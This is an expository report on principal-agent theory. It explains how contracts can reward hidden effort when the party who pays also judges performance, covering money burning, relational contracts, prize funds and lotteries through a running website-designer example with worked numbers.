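# Separating reward from performance assessment in principal-agent relationships

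## Principals, agents, and the jobs of judging and paying

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, and cannot directly see how much effort the agent puts in. Examples include shareholders and managers, landlords and tenant farmers, and clients and freelancers. A principal who wants good work will usually want to reward it, so somebody has to judge whether the work was good. The same party can judge and pay, as when the owner of a small shop watches her staff and gives them bonuses out of her own takings. Different parties can also do the two jobs, as in a company where supervisors write the appraisals and the shareholders' money funds the bonuses. The choice matters because whoever judges the work has interests too, and those interests differ depending on whether the judge also pays.

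Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, or hidden action. By the usual account, repeated in Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo's *Moral Hazard* (2016), fire insurers coined the term "moral hazard" in the nineteenth century to distinguish policyholders' carelessness from physical hazards such as lightning. As early as 1776, Adam Smith reported that French landowners complained of sharecroppers who used the landowner's cattle for carting instead of cultivation, because they kept all the profit from carting but had to share the crop. Laffont and Martimort's textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001) treats this misuse of the cattle as a typical hidden action. The problem arises only when the parties' interests conflict and nobody can measure the agent's behaviour perfectly, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a plain-language account of the work for which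 Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won that year's economics prize.

### Paying for a signal of effort

*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) starts with a website owner who hires a designer through a freelancing platform. Careful design takes the designer time and effort, but the owner gets the benefit, and she cannot tell how much care he took. If she offers a flat fee, he earns the same whatever he does, so he will choose the level of effort that is easiest for him. She cannot enforce a contract that requires careful work, because no court could tell whether he had broken it. She can instead tie his pay to something that careful work makes more likely, such as a rise in the number of visitors.

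A signal of this kind is noisy, because a sloppy site may draw more visitors than a careful one. The noise is essential to the problem. As Laffont and Martimort point out, if effort fully determined the number of visits, the owner and the court could infer the effort from the visitor count.

To put numbers on the costs, suppose that careful work ("effort" from here on) costs the designer 12 and is worth 40 to the owner on average, while a designer who makes no effort adds nothing. The good signal, say visits above an agreed figure in the first month, has probability 0.8 with effort and 0.3 without. Both parties care only about average amounts of money, not risk. The designer has no savings to forfeit, so his pay can never fall below zero, a constraint called limited liability.

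The owner first offers a contract, and the designer accepts or declines it. He then chooses whether to make the effort, the signal appears, and she pays. The cheapest contract for her gives him nothing after a bad signal and a bonus *b* after a good one. With effort he can expect 0.8*b* − 12, and without effort 0.3*b*. He will therefore make the effort only if

0.8*b* − 12 ≥ 0.3*b*

This condition is the incentive constraint. It reduces to 0.5*b* ≥ 12, so the smallest bonus that works is 12/(0.8 − 0.3) = 24. (At exactly 24 the designer is indifferent. The convention is that he then does what the principal prefers, and a cent more would settle it.)

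On average the owner pays 0.8 × 24 = 19.2, which is 7.2 more than the effort costs the designer. This 7.2 is the designer's agency rent, which he earns because the owner sees his performance imperfectly. A designer who does nothing still collects the bonus three times in ten, which is worth 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 to him, so effort has to leave him at least that well off. He is sure to accept the contract, since he can avoid any loss by doing nothing. The owner keeps 40 − 19.2 = 20.8 on average.

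For an effort cost *c* and probabilities *p* with effort and *q* without, the general formulas in Laffont and Martimort give a bonus of *c*/(*p* − *q*), expected pay of *pc*/(*p* − *q*) and a rent of *qc*/(*p* − *q*). If the owner could see the effort and prove it in court, she would pay 12 and keep 28. Work worth more than 12 is worth doing, but because of the rent the owner will commission it only if it is worth at least 19.2 to her. Jobs worth between 12 and 19.2 therefore go undone, though the job in the example, worth 40, is unaffected.

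Without the floor on pay, the rent would disappear. The owner could charge the designer 7.2 after a bad signal and pay him 16.8 after a good one. The difference is still 24, so he has the same incentive to make the effort, but his average pay is now 0.8 × 16.8 − 0.2 × 7.2 = 12. She could also sell him the whole project for 28 and let him keep what it earns. Dütting and colleagues call this solution trivial and unrealistic, because the principal normally has more money than the agent. A freelancer working for a fee probably could not afford to buy the website.

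The other standard way to make incentives costly is to assume that the agent dislikes risk and wants extra pay for accepting pay that depends partly on luck. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022), a survey of the field, treats this version as canonical, but the version with limited liability needs only arithmetic.

The owner's loss depends on the quality of the signal and the kind of error it contains. The first row below is the running example, and the other rows change only the signal.

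| Signal | Chance of bonus with effort | Chance without effort | Smallest bonus | Expected pay | Rent | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.8 | 0.3 | 24 | 19.2 | 7.2 | 20.8 |
| Effort never goes unnoticed | 1 | 0.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 5.1 | 22.9 |
| Idleness never passes for effort | 0.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Idleness often passes for effort | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60 | 48 | 36 | a loss of 8 |
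| Two independent signals, bonus only if both are good | 0.64 | 0.09 | 21.8 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 26.0 |

When a hard-working designer has bad luck, it costs the owner little, because a larger bonus makes up for it and the designer does not mind the risk. The rent comes from undeserved bonuses. In the fourth row, these are so common that the owner does better to pay nothing and stop trying to induce effort.

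In the last row, adding a second signal raises what the owner keeps by about 5.2, so she would pay up to that much for it. Laffont and Martimort prove that when pay cannot fall below a minimum, the cheapest scheme puts the whole reward on the result that is the strongest evidence of effort, which here is two good signals together. The example is a simple case of the informativeness principle, that pay should depend on anything that carries information about what the agent did. Holmström and Steven Shavell published the principle independently in 1979. It is also the basic reason for employing people to assess the work of others.

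### Who observes, who decides and who pays

Everyday phrases like "the boss decides on the bonuses" combine three separate jobs. The first is to observe the agent's performance and report it. Whoever does this is the assessor, who may be the principal or a third party such as a supervisor, a reviewer or an auditor. The second is to set the pay rule, which fixes how much the agent is paid for each possible report. The third is to bear the cost, so that a bonus of 24 leaves whoever pays it 24 poorer.

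| Case | Observes and reports | Sets the pay rule | Bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-manager of a small firm | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| Middle manager with a bonus pool | The manager | The firm sets the total, the manager often the shares | The firm's shareholders |
| Outside auditor of a company's accounts | The auditor | The board, for the shareholders | The shareholders |

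The owner-manager does all three jobs. If she reports a bad month, she keeps the money.

A middle manager watches the staff and writes their appraisals, but their bonuses do not come out of her salary. If her firm lets her decide how to divide the bonus pool, she also does part of the job of paying. If the firm fixes the size of the pool in advance, a harsh report on one employee moves money to a colleague and saves the shareholders nothing. She has little financial reason to be harsh, and she may well lean towards leniency, reporting better performance than she saw.

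In the auditor's case, the agents are the company's managers and the principal is the body of shareholders. The managers' bonuses may depend on profit, and the auditor checks the accounts that show the profit. The auditor has no say over the bonus formula and does not pay the bonuses. The company pays the auditor a fee for judging, which can greatly affect the auditor's independence, but this fee is separate from the bonuses that the judgement affects.

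The most important distinction is whether the party who assesses performance also bears the cost of the reward. The roles are combined when the assessor bears that cost and split when someone else does. Job titles are a poor guide to which arrangement applies, so the practical test is who keeps the money after a bad assessment. For example, a department head who pays bonuses from her departmental budget is close to the owner-manager's position if she can spend what is left over on new equipment. If the leftover money goes back to head office, she is in the middle manager's position.

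### What a court can check

So far the designer's contract has relied on a visitor count. The count is verifiable, meaning that either side can prove it to a court, so a contract can depend on it. The owner had to pay on a signal like this because effort was not verifiable. But signals can also be unverifiable. Laffont and Martimort describe cases where principal and agent both know what happened but no third party, in particular no court, can observe it. A subjective evaluation is even harder to prove, because it rests on what the assessor privately saw, which the agent may not know. In the model of Lang (2023), for example, a contract can refer only to the principal's evaluation and the agent's self-assessment, both of which are statements by interested parties.

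Principals could avoid such evaluations by paying only for what they can count, but counts often measure performance poorly. The Nobel Prize account gives the example of teachers. If their salaries depend on test scores, they may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking, which are as important and harder to measure. A head teacher who sits in on lessons can notice both. But her verdict is "soft" information, as Georgiadis says of supervisors' evaluations in general, and no court will enforce a contract that depends on it.

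An assessor can hide hard information but not forge it, whereas she can report soft information however she likes. A log of a website crash is hard because a reviewer who has it can delete it, but one who never saw a crash cannot produce it. The opinion that the layout looks dated is soft because anyone can claim to hold it, sincerely or not. Laffont and Martimort use the same idea in a footnote about an agent who can show how much he has produced. He can destroy some of his output to appear to have made less, but he cannot appear to have made more. Hard information therefore allows lies in only one direction, which depends on whether good or bad work leaves the evidence. Hardness also differs from verifiability, since a crash log on the reviewer's laptop is already hard, but a court cannot use it to verify the crash until she hands it over.

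This report compares arrangements by their incentive gap, which is what the principal loses relative to a benchmark in which performance can be proved in court and checking can be promised in advance. The gap arises because it is hard to get someone to look at the signal and report it truthfully. In the example, the benchmark leaves the owner with 20.8. If another arrangement leaves her with 15, its incentive gap is 5.8. If it produces no effort and she pays nothing, the gap is the full 20.8. The designer's rent of 7.2 is not part of the gap, because the owner pays it in the benchmark too. Laffont and Martimort's "agency cost" is a different measure, the loss relative to a world in which effort itself is verifiable. It comes from noise in the signal, and in the benchmark it is 28 − 20.8 = 7.2.

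In the benchmark, the website's visitor count is public and free to read, so it makes no difference who judges and who pays. If the owner denies that the site reached its target, the designer takes the log to court and gets his 24. If a friendly go-between certifies a success that never happened, the owner produces the same log and pays nothing. Whoever holds the three jobs, the owner still keeps 20.8 on average. In 1835 the computing pioneer Charles Babbage wished that factory machines could register the work they performed, as a steam engine's counter registers its strokes, because such a device "removes one of the sources of disagreement between parties".

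Even this benchmark depends on a kind of assessor, the court. Laffont and Martimort assume the court is benevolent, but admit that this assumption only looks harmless. Judges may need their own incentives to enforce contracts, and in their textbook Laffont and Martimort rely on judges' wish to keep a good reputation.

The benchmark fails when performance is unverifiable or takes time or money to observe. In the first case, if only the owner knows that the signal was good, she saves 24 by calling it bad. In the second, whoever must check the signal has a reason not to, and a designer who expects that has little reason to make the effort.

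## When the one who pays also judges

Suppose the website has no visitor counter, so the only signal of the designer's care is the owner's own opinion of the finished site. The odds are the same as before: she will like it with probability 0.8 if he made the effort and 0.3 if he did not. She also pays the bonus, so the roles are combined. If the two will never deal with each other again, he has no reason to work. The argument rests on four premises:

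1. Only the owner knows what she thinks of the site.
2. The designer's pay can depend on nothing except what she reports.
3. He receives exactly what she pays.
4. She makes whichever report costs her least.

The contract that worked with the visitor count, which paid the designer 24 after a good signal and nothing after a bad one, fails when the signal is the owner's own report. She reports after the site is finished, so her report doesn't change what the site is worth to her. Calling it bad saves her 24, so she calls it bad even if she likes it. The designer anticipates this and expects no pay however hard he works, so he makes no effort, and the incentive gap is the full 20.8.

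Changing the amounts does not help, as Georgiadis proves in the lecture notes *Principal-Agent Problem with Subjective Evaluations*. The owner will report a good opinion truthfully only if doing so costs her no more than reporting a bad one, and vice versa. She will therefore report both truthfully only if they cost her the same. Since the designer receives what she pays, his pay is then the same whatever she reports.

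Making her pay a penalty whenever the designer protests won't keep her honest if there is no third party to take the money. The penalty then goes to the designer, so he will protest against honest reports too, as Lang (2023) points out in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*.

Every known solution drops one of the premises. If an outside assessor inspects the site, the owner is no longer the only one who can observe the designer's performance. With a verifiable measure, even a crude one, the contract can depend on something besides her report. If she needs the designer again next year, underrating him to save money now may cost her more later. The other solutions separate what she pays from what he receives. She can divide a fixed prize fund among several designers, so that she saves nothing by marking one of them down. She can also pay him partly by lottery, which is worth less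 to a designer who dislikes risk than it costs her, or commit to throwing money away.

### Paying the same whatever the report

In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, W. Bentley MacLeod (2003) worked out a contract in which the principal commits to spending the same total whatever she reports. After a good report the agent gets all of it, and after a bad report some of it goes to neither of them. Economists call this money burning, although paying the money to an outsider works just as well as destroying it.

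In the example, the owner sets aside 24. She gives it to the designer if she reports that she likes the site and burns it if she reports that she does not. A false bad report therefore saves her nothing. This makes her indifferent between the two reports, and she is again assumed to do what the contract intends. The designer faces the same bonus as in the benchmark, so he makes the effort and can expect 0.8 × 24 = 19.2. The owner always gives up the full 24, of which she burns 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 on average. She keeps 40 − 24 = 16, compared with 20.8 in the benchmark and nothing without burning.

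The incentive gap is therefore 4.8. The owner would pay up to that much for an honest outside assessor who saw what she sees, because the assessor would make burning money unnecessary. An owner who could not commit to burning money would pay up to 20.8 for the same assessor.

With an effort cost of *c* and probabilities *p* and *q* of a good signal with and without effort, the average waste is (1 − *p*)*c*/(*p* − *q*). It depends heavily on how often good work gets a bad report:

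| Signal | Owner always pays | Designer expects | Burned on average | Owner keeps | Owner keeps in benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 24 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 16 | 20.8 |
| Effort never goes unnoticed | 17.1 | 17.1 | 0 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Idleness never passes for effort | 15 | 12 | 3 | 25 | 28 |

In the benchmark, a hard-working designer's bad luck cost the owner little, because she kept the pay he missed after a bad signal. Here, nobody gets that money. If effort always earned her approval, she would never have to carry out the threat, and the gap between the two cases would disappear.

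Georgiadis raises the possibility of recovering the waste by selling a third party the right to the burned money in advance. In the example, a fair price would be 4.8, which would bring the owner's net cost down to 19.2 and close the gap. But the scheme works only if the buyer and the owner cannot make a side deal, because the buyer would gain 24 from every bad report and could secretly offer the owner a share for making one.

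### More than two grades

Most appraisals have more than two grades, and most employees dislike risk. For that case MacLeod reached a starker result, which Qian (2014) states in full in *Three Essays on Subjective Performance Evaluation*. The principal still spends the same total at every grade. The agent receives all of it except at the worst grade, which is the only one where the principal burns any money.

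To see why, suppose the owner forms two independent opinions, one of the layout and one of the text, each with the odds of the running example. Two bad opinions have probability 0.04 if the designer works and 0.49 if he does not. Exactly one bad opinion has probability 0.32 if he works and 0.42 if he does not. To make him work, the burning must cost him 12 more on average when he is idle than when he works. The owner can achieve this by burning 26.7 after two bad opinions (26.7 × (0.49 − 0.04) ≈ 12), which wastes only 1.1 on average when he works. If she burned money only after exactly one bad opinion, she would have to burn 120 each time and would waste 38.4 on average, because that outcome is nearly as likely when he works as when he does not.

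Georgiadis proves this intuition. At any grade where the principal burns money, she could let the agent keep a little more at no extra cost to herself. This would make the job more attractive but weaken incentives, and if her contract is already the best one, the two effects must exactly offset each other. The harm to incentives depends on how much more likely that grade is without effort than with it. Because this ratio differs from grade to grade, the two effects can balance only at the worst grade.

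When only the boss can see performance, pay is compressed, and everyone above the bottom grade earns the same. If a court could verify performance, pay would rise with every grade. Managers who rate but do not pay also tend to bunch their ratings, though for different reasons, so one cannot tell from flat pay alone which arrangement produced it. MacLeod used the same model to warn that discrimination lowers both a worker's pay and performance, so a study that controls for performance may understate the discrimination.

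The extreme form of compression depends on an assumption about the agent, however. In MacLeod's model the agent's utility falls without limit as his pay approaches zero. Qian drops this assumption and finds a threshold instead: the agent gets full pay above some level of performance and nothing below it. The two opinions about the website show why, since the designer's pay has a floor of zero and he does not mind risk:

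| When the owner burns the money | Owner always pays | Burned on average | Designer's rent | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after two bad opinions | 26.7 | 1.1 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Unless both opinions are good | 21.8 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 18.2 |

Burning money only at the worst grade wastes less, but it leaves the designer with a large rent, which is part of the total cost the owner wants to minimise. Qian finds the same conflict in an example with three periods of work. If the principal burns money only after three bad signals, she must set aside 18.96 times the cost of one period's effort. If she burns some after every bad signal, and more as they accumulate, 10.72 times that cost is enough. The principal therefore chooses the second scheme to minimise her costs, although a planner who wanted to minimise waste would choose the first.

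The table also shows that extra information is worth less when the owner who pays also judges. A second signal raises what the owner keeps by only 2.2, from 16 to 18.2, compared with 5.2 in the benchmark.

### When the agent has a view of his own

The designer has usually seen his own work and can often guess what the owner really thinks of it, although so far we have assumed he can't. MacLeod (1999), in *A Note on the Optimality of Bonus Pay*, derived the best contract for when the agent can guess. The principal pays a bonus when she finds the work acceptable and a penalty when the agent disputes a bad evaluation. The more closely their opinions agree, the smaller the loss from subjective evaluation.

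Suppose the designer's opinion of the site matches the owner's nine times in ten. She pays him 24 after a good report and nothing after a bad one, but if he disputes a bad report she must burn 24/0.9 = 26.7. If she likes the site but calls it bad, he will dispute the report with probability 0.9, so she burns 24 on average, which is exactly what she saves by not paying him. When she does dislike the site, he disputes the report only one time in ten. The average waste therefore falls from 4.8 to 0.2 × 0.1 × 26.7, or about 0.5. If his opinion were unrelated to hers and he disputed half of all bad reports, the penalty would have to be 48 and the average waste would again be 4.8. The designer must not receive the penalty, or he would dispute every bad report.

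The usual explanation for why someone has to burn money is that the parties are dividing a fixed sum, so one can gain only what the other loses. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited* (Chen, Chen and Ho, 2016) shows that this explanation is incomplete when both parties have a signal. In its proof, the need to burn money comes from the correlation between the two signals, and without correlation a contract can sometimes avoid burning any. In the paper's counterexample, the agent earns 100 if the two reports match and nothing if they differ. At the intended level of effort, the reports match half the time whatever either party says, so neither gains by lying, but a little more effort makes a match slightly more likely. This contract fails if the two signals are correlated at all, as two opinions of the same website surely would be.

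Chen and colleagues also found an error in MacLeod's proof that the agent's pay should depend only on the principal's opinion. The result still holds when each signal has two possible values and the agent's signal adds no information to the principal's, but they found a counterexample with three values. If the agent's signal is more precise, it can be better for the principal's spending to depend only on the agent's report.

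### What the burned money stands for

Hardly anyone literally burns money. Bester and Münster (2013), in *Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information*, call examples of payments to third parties "rather hard to come by" and repeat one from the literature, in which some baseball teams fine their players and the money goes to charity. They note that MacLeod used money burning as shorthand for a long conflict inside an organisation or the end of a valuable working relationship. A designer who thinks a verdict unfair may quarrel with the owner, leave before the next job or take her to court. The owner then loses time, has to look for a replacement or pays lawyers, and none of what she loses goes to the designer.

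The principal in MacLeod's model commits in advance to burning money in specified cases, whereas an angry employee decides for himself when to fight, so real conflict may not serve the same purpose as the contract. MacLeod, Valle Lara and Zehnder (2020) tested this in the laboratory in *Worker Empowerment and Subjective Evaluation*. A worker chose high or low effort, both sides received private and imperfect signals of the result, and the principal decided whether to pay a bonus. In one treatment, the worker could then start a conflict that was costly to the principal. Participants played 15 rounds with changing partners.

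Allowing conflict made bonuses more common, but the rise in effort was small and statistically insignificant, and the damage outweighed the gain. About half the workers punished principals, and many of them did so whenever they had worked hard and received no bonus, even if their own signal was bad. Such workers punish principals for true reports as well as false ones, which pushes principals towards paying everyone and leaves a selfish worker with no reason to make an effort.

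Letting the players announce their plans beforehand did not help, and neither did asking them to sign a code under which bonuses should follow results. Conflict raised total earnings only when the experimenters combined the code with a grievance process that required workers to confirm that the principal had broken the code before punishing. Nobody checked these complaints and lying carried no penalty, so the players had the same options as before. The experiment supports the idea that conflict can replace a burning clause, but only where both sides agree on what deserves punishment.

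Dismissal is also wasteful, but Bester and Münster argue that it wastes less than burning money. Burning a sum costs the principal the same whether the work was good or bad. But if she has to give up part of the agent's output when she dismisses him, she loses something valuable by falsely reporting bad work and little by reporting it honestly. For example, a website owner who may use the site only if she pays for it will pay 24 for a site that is worth more than that to her and refuse a poor one. In their model, which also includes a noisy public signal, the principal burns money only as a supplement to dismissal, and only when she would lose too little from dismissal to stay honest. This happens when she dismisses the agent early, before he has completed much that she could lose. MacLeod's conclusion that a good incentive contract does not need the threat of dismissal still holds, but dismissal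 can reduce the waste.

### Renegotiation and adjustable orders

The most damaging objection to money burning is that both parties want to stop it. Suppose the owner has reported a bad site and is about to burn the 24. She could offer the designer 12 to cancel the contract and keep the other 12, leaving both better off. Lang explains that if they expect this, a bad report costs the owner 12 and a good one costs her 24, so she always reports a bad site. The designer gets 12 whether he works or not, so he does not work. A different split would not fix this. If the designer got the whole 24, his pay would be the same after either report, so he still would not work.

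This weakens some interpretations of money burning more than others. The parties can settle a threatened lawsuit, which is this sort of bargain, but they cannot recover a month already lost to a quarrel. A charity with a legal right to the money could refuse to give it up, though it too might accept a share. The owner in the example therefore keeps 16 only if she can make the waste irrevocable.

Even without renegotiation, there may be a cheaper way to keep the principal honest. *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting* (Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort, 2026) studies a buyer who orders goods from a seller. Only the seller knows his cost per unit, which he is tempted to overstate, and there is no hidden effort. After he states his cost, the buyer privately receives a signal of the true cost. She would like to pay less when the signal suggests that he exaggerated, but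 if reporting such a signal simply lowered the price, she would always report one.

Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort show that the buyer should usually burn nothing and vary the size of her order instead, even though burning enough money after suspicious signals would let her order the efficient quantity and leave the seller no profit. Suppose *q* units are worth 2√*q* to her, the form they use in their example. After a reassuring signal she takes 9 units and pays 3, and after a suspicious one she takes 4 units and pays 1. Her net gain is 6 − 3 = 3 in the first case and 4 − 1 = 3 in the second, so she has no reason to misreport the signal. A seller with a true cost of 0.25 per unit earns 0.75 in the first case and nothing in the second, so he is still penalized when his claim looks doubtful. Cutting the order sacrifices some profitable trade, but it also saves the cost of making the forgone units,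 whereas burning money saves nothing.

Money burning returns in their model in two situations. In the first, the signal conflicts so strongly with the seller's claim that the buyer cancels the order. She then has no quantity left to cut, and burning money as well further discourages exaggeration. In the second, the parties must fix the size of the order before the signal arrives, perhaps because the seller has to build a plant of a certain capacity. The buyer's payment and the burned money must then add up to a constant, as in MacLeod's contract. If she can burn only modest sums, burning lowers the seller's profit without changing the quantity. If she can burn more, she can also order a larger and more efficient quantity.

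The website is a fixed order because the owner judges it only after the designer has finished, when she can no longer change how much she buys. If she commissioned the site page by page, she could respond to a disappointing start by ordering fewer pages.

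## How a paying judge can be made believable

Several arrangements can keep the owner honest without an outside assessor, and some leave her almost as much as she would keep if a court could check the work. These arrangements are the best argument for letting the party who pays also judge.

### Paying now to keep future profits

Suppose the owner orders a new site every month indefinitely. She and the designer can now judge a site equally well, but neither can prove in court whether it is good. They agree informally on a bonus of 24 for each good site. If she ever withholds a bonus he has earned, he will never make an effort for her again. Economists call such an agreement, which rests on the value of future dealings, a relational contract.

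Withholding the bonus gains her 24 at once and costs her 20.8 on average in every later month. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value to her today of one unit of money next month. Her future profits are then worth 20.8 × δ/(1 − δ) today, and she will pay as long as

20.8 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 24

This holds if δ is at least 24/44.8, or about 0.54. The owner then keeps 20.8 a month, as in the benchmark, and the incentive gap is zero. The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be no next job. Ignoring interest, the owner must have at least a 54% chance of needing another site after each one. A shop that changes its site every month easily meets this condition, unlike a couple who want a site for their wedding.

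Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) show in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that a bonus is credible only if the profits the firm expects from the next period onwards are worth more than the bonus. Their argument also covers a succession of workers who each stay for one period, provided that each learns how the firm treated the others. A client on a freelancing platform may therefore pay a designer the bonus she promised so that future designers will trust her promises.

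In one model, workers can choose any level of effort, so an impatient firm can offer a smaller bonus and get less work. In a numerical example, a bonus of 1 induces the ideal effort. A firm with a discount rate of 5% per period can credibly promise that much, at 7% it can promise only 0.89, and at 10% no promise is credible. In practice, such bonuses can be large. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on management's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

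A verifiable measure can undermine this kind of trust. Suppose the owner also has a visitor counter that registers success with probability 0.8 after effort and 0.4 without, and whose errors are independent of those in the shared opinion. A contract based on the counter alone would leave her 16 a month. If she pays an informal bonus of 23.1 only when both the counter and the shared opinion are good, she keeps 25.2. But if she cheats, she can still use the counter-based contract, so cheating costs her only 9.2 a month, and δ must now be at least 0.71. Baker and colleagues prove that a measure close enough to perfect makes every informal bonus impossible, because the firm has so little to lose by breaking its word.

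A poor measure can have the opposite effect. If the counter registers success with probability 0.6 even without effort, no contract based on it alone is profitable, so an owner who cheats is left without a profitable contract. Using the counter together with the shared opinion raises her monthly profit from 20.8 to 23.3 and slightly lowers the discount factor she needs, to 0.53.

### When only the owner knows what she thinks

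If the designer cannot see whether the owner likes a site, he cannot tell whether she is being honest when she refuses the bonus. Jonathan Levin's 2003 solution makes every refusal risky for the employer. Suppose δ is 0.9, the owner could not replace the designer, and he could easily find another client as good. After each bad report they roll a die, and if it shows a six they part for good. She keeps 16 a month while they work together, so the future is worth 16 × 0.9/0.1 = 144 to her. A one-in-six chance of losing that costs her 24 on average, the same amount she saves by not paying the bonus.

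The 16 is the same amount the employer kept by burning money, because her profit is what it would be if she paid the bonus every period, whether or not the work was good (Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman 2022, *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation*). A long relationship gives her something valuable to destroy but does not by itself reduce the waste.

Judging less often can make a paying judge believable. In *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2005), the principal says nothing until the last job is done and burns money only if every job was bad. The table applies Fuchs's formula to the website, ignoring interest.

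| Sites before the verdict | Burned if all are bad | Chance of this with effort | Average waste | Average waste per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.04 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.008 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 46.9 million | 1 in 9.8 million | 4.8 | 0.48 |

The average waste stays at 4.8 however many sites there are, because a single threat motivates all the work. While the designer does not know the owner's opinion, any site might be the one that saves him from that threat. If he learned that an early site had pleased her, he would be safe and could stop trying. This is why, as Fuchs proves, any informative feedback along the way makes the contract unworkable when there is no discounting.

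The obvious difficulty is that the owner has to set aside in advance all the money she may have to burn. For two sites that is 120, though the sites are worth only 80 to her. Qian's cheaper rule for two periods is to burn the money unless the owner likes both sites. It needs a fund of only 43.6 and leaves her 18.2 per site, compared with 16 if she judges each site separately. Postponing the verdict therefore still helps her, but the gain is much smaller than in the table.

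In an open-ended relationship, the principal can destroy no more than the relationship's value by ending it. Fuchs shows that more patient parties can go longer between reviews, and that the loss becomes negligible as they become very patient. He also shows that the parties can reach any achievable outcome with a constant wage, no bonus and no feedback until the principal dismisses the agent. A workplace without bonuses may therefore still depend on the boss's private judgement.

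Silence works less well if the designer can guess what the owner thinks. Chan and Zheng (2009) find that the loss grows as the owner's and designer's evaluations become more correlated, and approaches Fuchs's figure as the correlation falls to zero. Their best contract also penalizes late failures more than early ones, so if two agents have the same number of good evaluations, the one who improved earns more than the one who declined. This discourages agents from coasting after a good start.

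Bhaskar and colleagues raise a more basic objection to both Levin's and Fuchs's schemes. The owner is honest only because she is exactly indifferent between the two reports, so any small private consideration will decide which one she gives, perhaps even, in their words, "whether or not she has a pen and checkbook handy". She will pay the bonus to keep the designer if next month's sites are worth slightly more to her than usual, and withhold it if they are worth slightly less, regardless of his work. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that when such small shocks persist from one period to the next, no equilibrium exists in which the agent reliably works. Burning money has the same weakness, since an owner who has to give the bonus to charity may care a little about the charity.

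Their remedy is to have both parties report at the same time. The designer states whether he made the effort, the owner states whether she liked the site, and a mismatch slightly raises the chance that the relationship ends. This gives the owner a reason to be truthful if her opinion helps her predict his report. It does so only if he is sometimes idle, so he has to skip the effort occasionally, at random. The idleness and the mismatches can be rare enough to cost almost nothing, but the basic waste remains, and the owner in the example still keeps just under 16 when they report every month. The relational contract with a shared opinion needs no such remedy, because the owner strictly prefers to pay when δ is comfortably above 0.54, and small shocks do not change that preference.

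### A prize that someone must win

An owner with two designers can promise a fixed prize to whichever does better, so her costs do not depend on her verdict. Economists trace the idea to Carmichael (1983) and Malcomson (1984).

Suppose each designer builds one site and the owner gives the prize to the one whose site she likes, tossing a coin if she likes both or neither. If both designers work, each wins with probability 0.5. If one is idle, he wins outright only when she likes his site and not the other, which has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A tie has probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and he wins half of those. His chance is therefore 0.06 + 0.19 = 0.25. Working raises it by 0.25, so the prize must be 12/0.25 = 48 to cover the cost of his effort.

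Nobody burns any money, but the owner pays 24 per designer and keeps 16, no more than she kept by burning it. The designers receive what she would have burned. The real saving comes with larger groups. Suppose that all the designers whose sites she likes share the fund equally, and that everyone shares it if she likes none of the sites. With two designers, this gives the same incentives as the coin. The fund that makes everyone work is then as follows:

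| Designers | Fund | Fund per designer | Owner keeps per designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 77.4 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 96.2 | 19.2 | 20.8 |

As the group grows, the fraction of good sites becomes more predictable, and the fund works almost like an ordinary bonus of 24 for each good site. An owner with four designers would pay only about 0.2 per designer for an honest outside assessor, while an owner who has to burn money would pay 4.8.

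Firms achieve something similar when they fix in advance how many employees may receive each grade, as General Electric did with its "vitality curve". Zábojník (2010) points out in *Subjective Evaluations with Performance Feedback* that this fixes the wage bill, so a manager cannot save money by grading harshly. But employees then learn less about their own ability from their grades, especially in a small group, where a quota may force the manager to give a bad grade to someone who did well.

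A prize fund needs a verifiable total and at least two agents who do comparable work, and it tempts those agents to agree not to work. If both designers in the first example do nothing, each still has a 0.5 chance of winning the prize of 48, so each expects 24 and avoids the 12 that effort would cost. A designer who broke this pact by working would raise his chance to 0.75, but the extra 12 in expected prize money would only cover the cost of his effort. A slightly larger prize would break up a pact between strangers, but colleagues who meet every day can punish each other for working.

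A designer can also win by sabotaging his rival's site. Qian studies this kind of sabotage in teams where the principal must spend a fixed amount and treats the agents unequally. He finds that she may be unable to prevent it, and that even when she can, the possibility of sabotage may make it more expensive to get everyone to work. The owner's indifference is also a weakness because she pays 48 whoever wins. If she personally likes one designer slightly better, she has no financial reason not to give him the prize.

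### Pay that depends on luck

Lang bases his contracts on a difference in attitudes to risk. If the designer dislikes risk more than the owner does, a lottery can cost the owner as much as a sure wage but be worth less to the designer.

Suppose the value the designer puts on a sum of money is its square root. A sure 100 is worth 10 to him. A coin toss between 0 and 200 is worth half the square root of 200, or about 7.1, the same as a sure 50. The owner pays him 100 if she reports that she likes his site, and tosses a coin for 0 or 200 if she reports that she doesn't. Both reports cost her 100 on average, and she cares only about averages, so she has no reason to lie. He prefers the sure 100 by about 2.9 on his own scale. Since effort raises his chance of a good report by 0.5, he will work if the burden of the effort is no more than about 1.5 on that scale.

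The owner could get the same result by giving him 50 after a bad report and burning the other 50, so the coin does not save her any money. Its advantage is that it survives renegotiation, because once the coin has landed, the winner will refuse to reopen the deal. Before the toss, however, both would prefer to settle for a sure 75, so the contract has to trigger the toss as soon as the owner reports.

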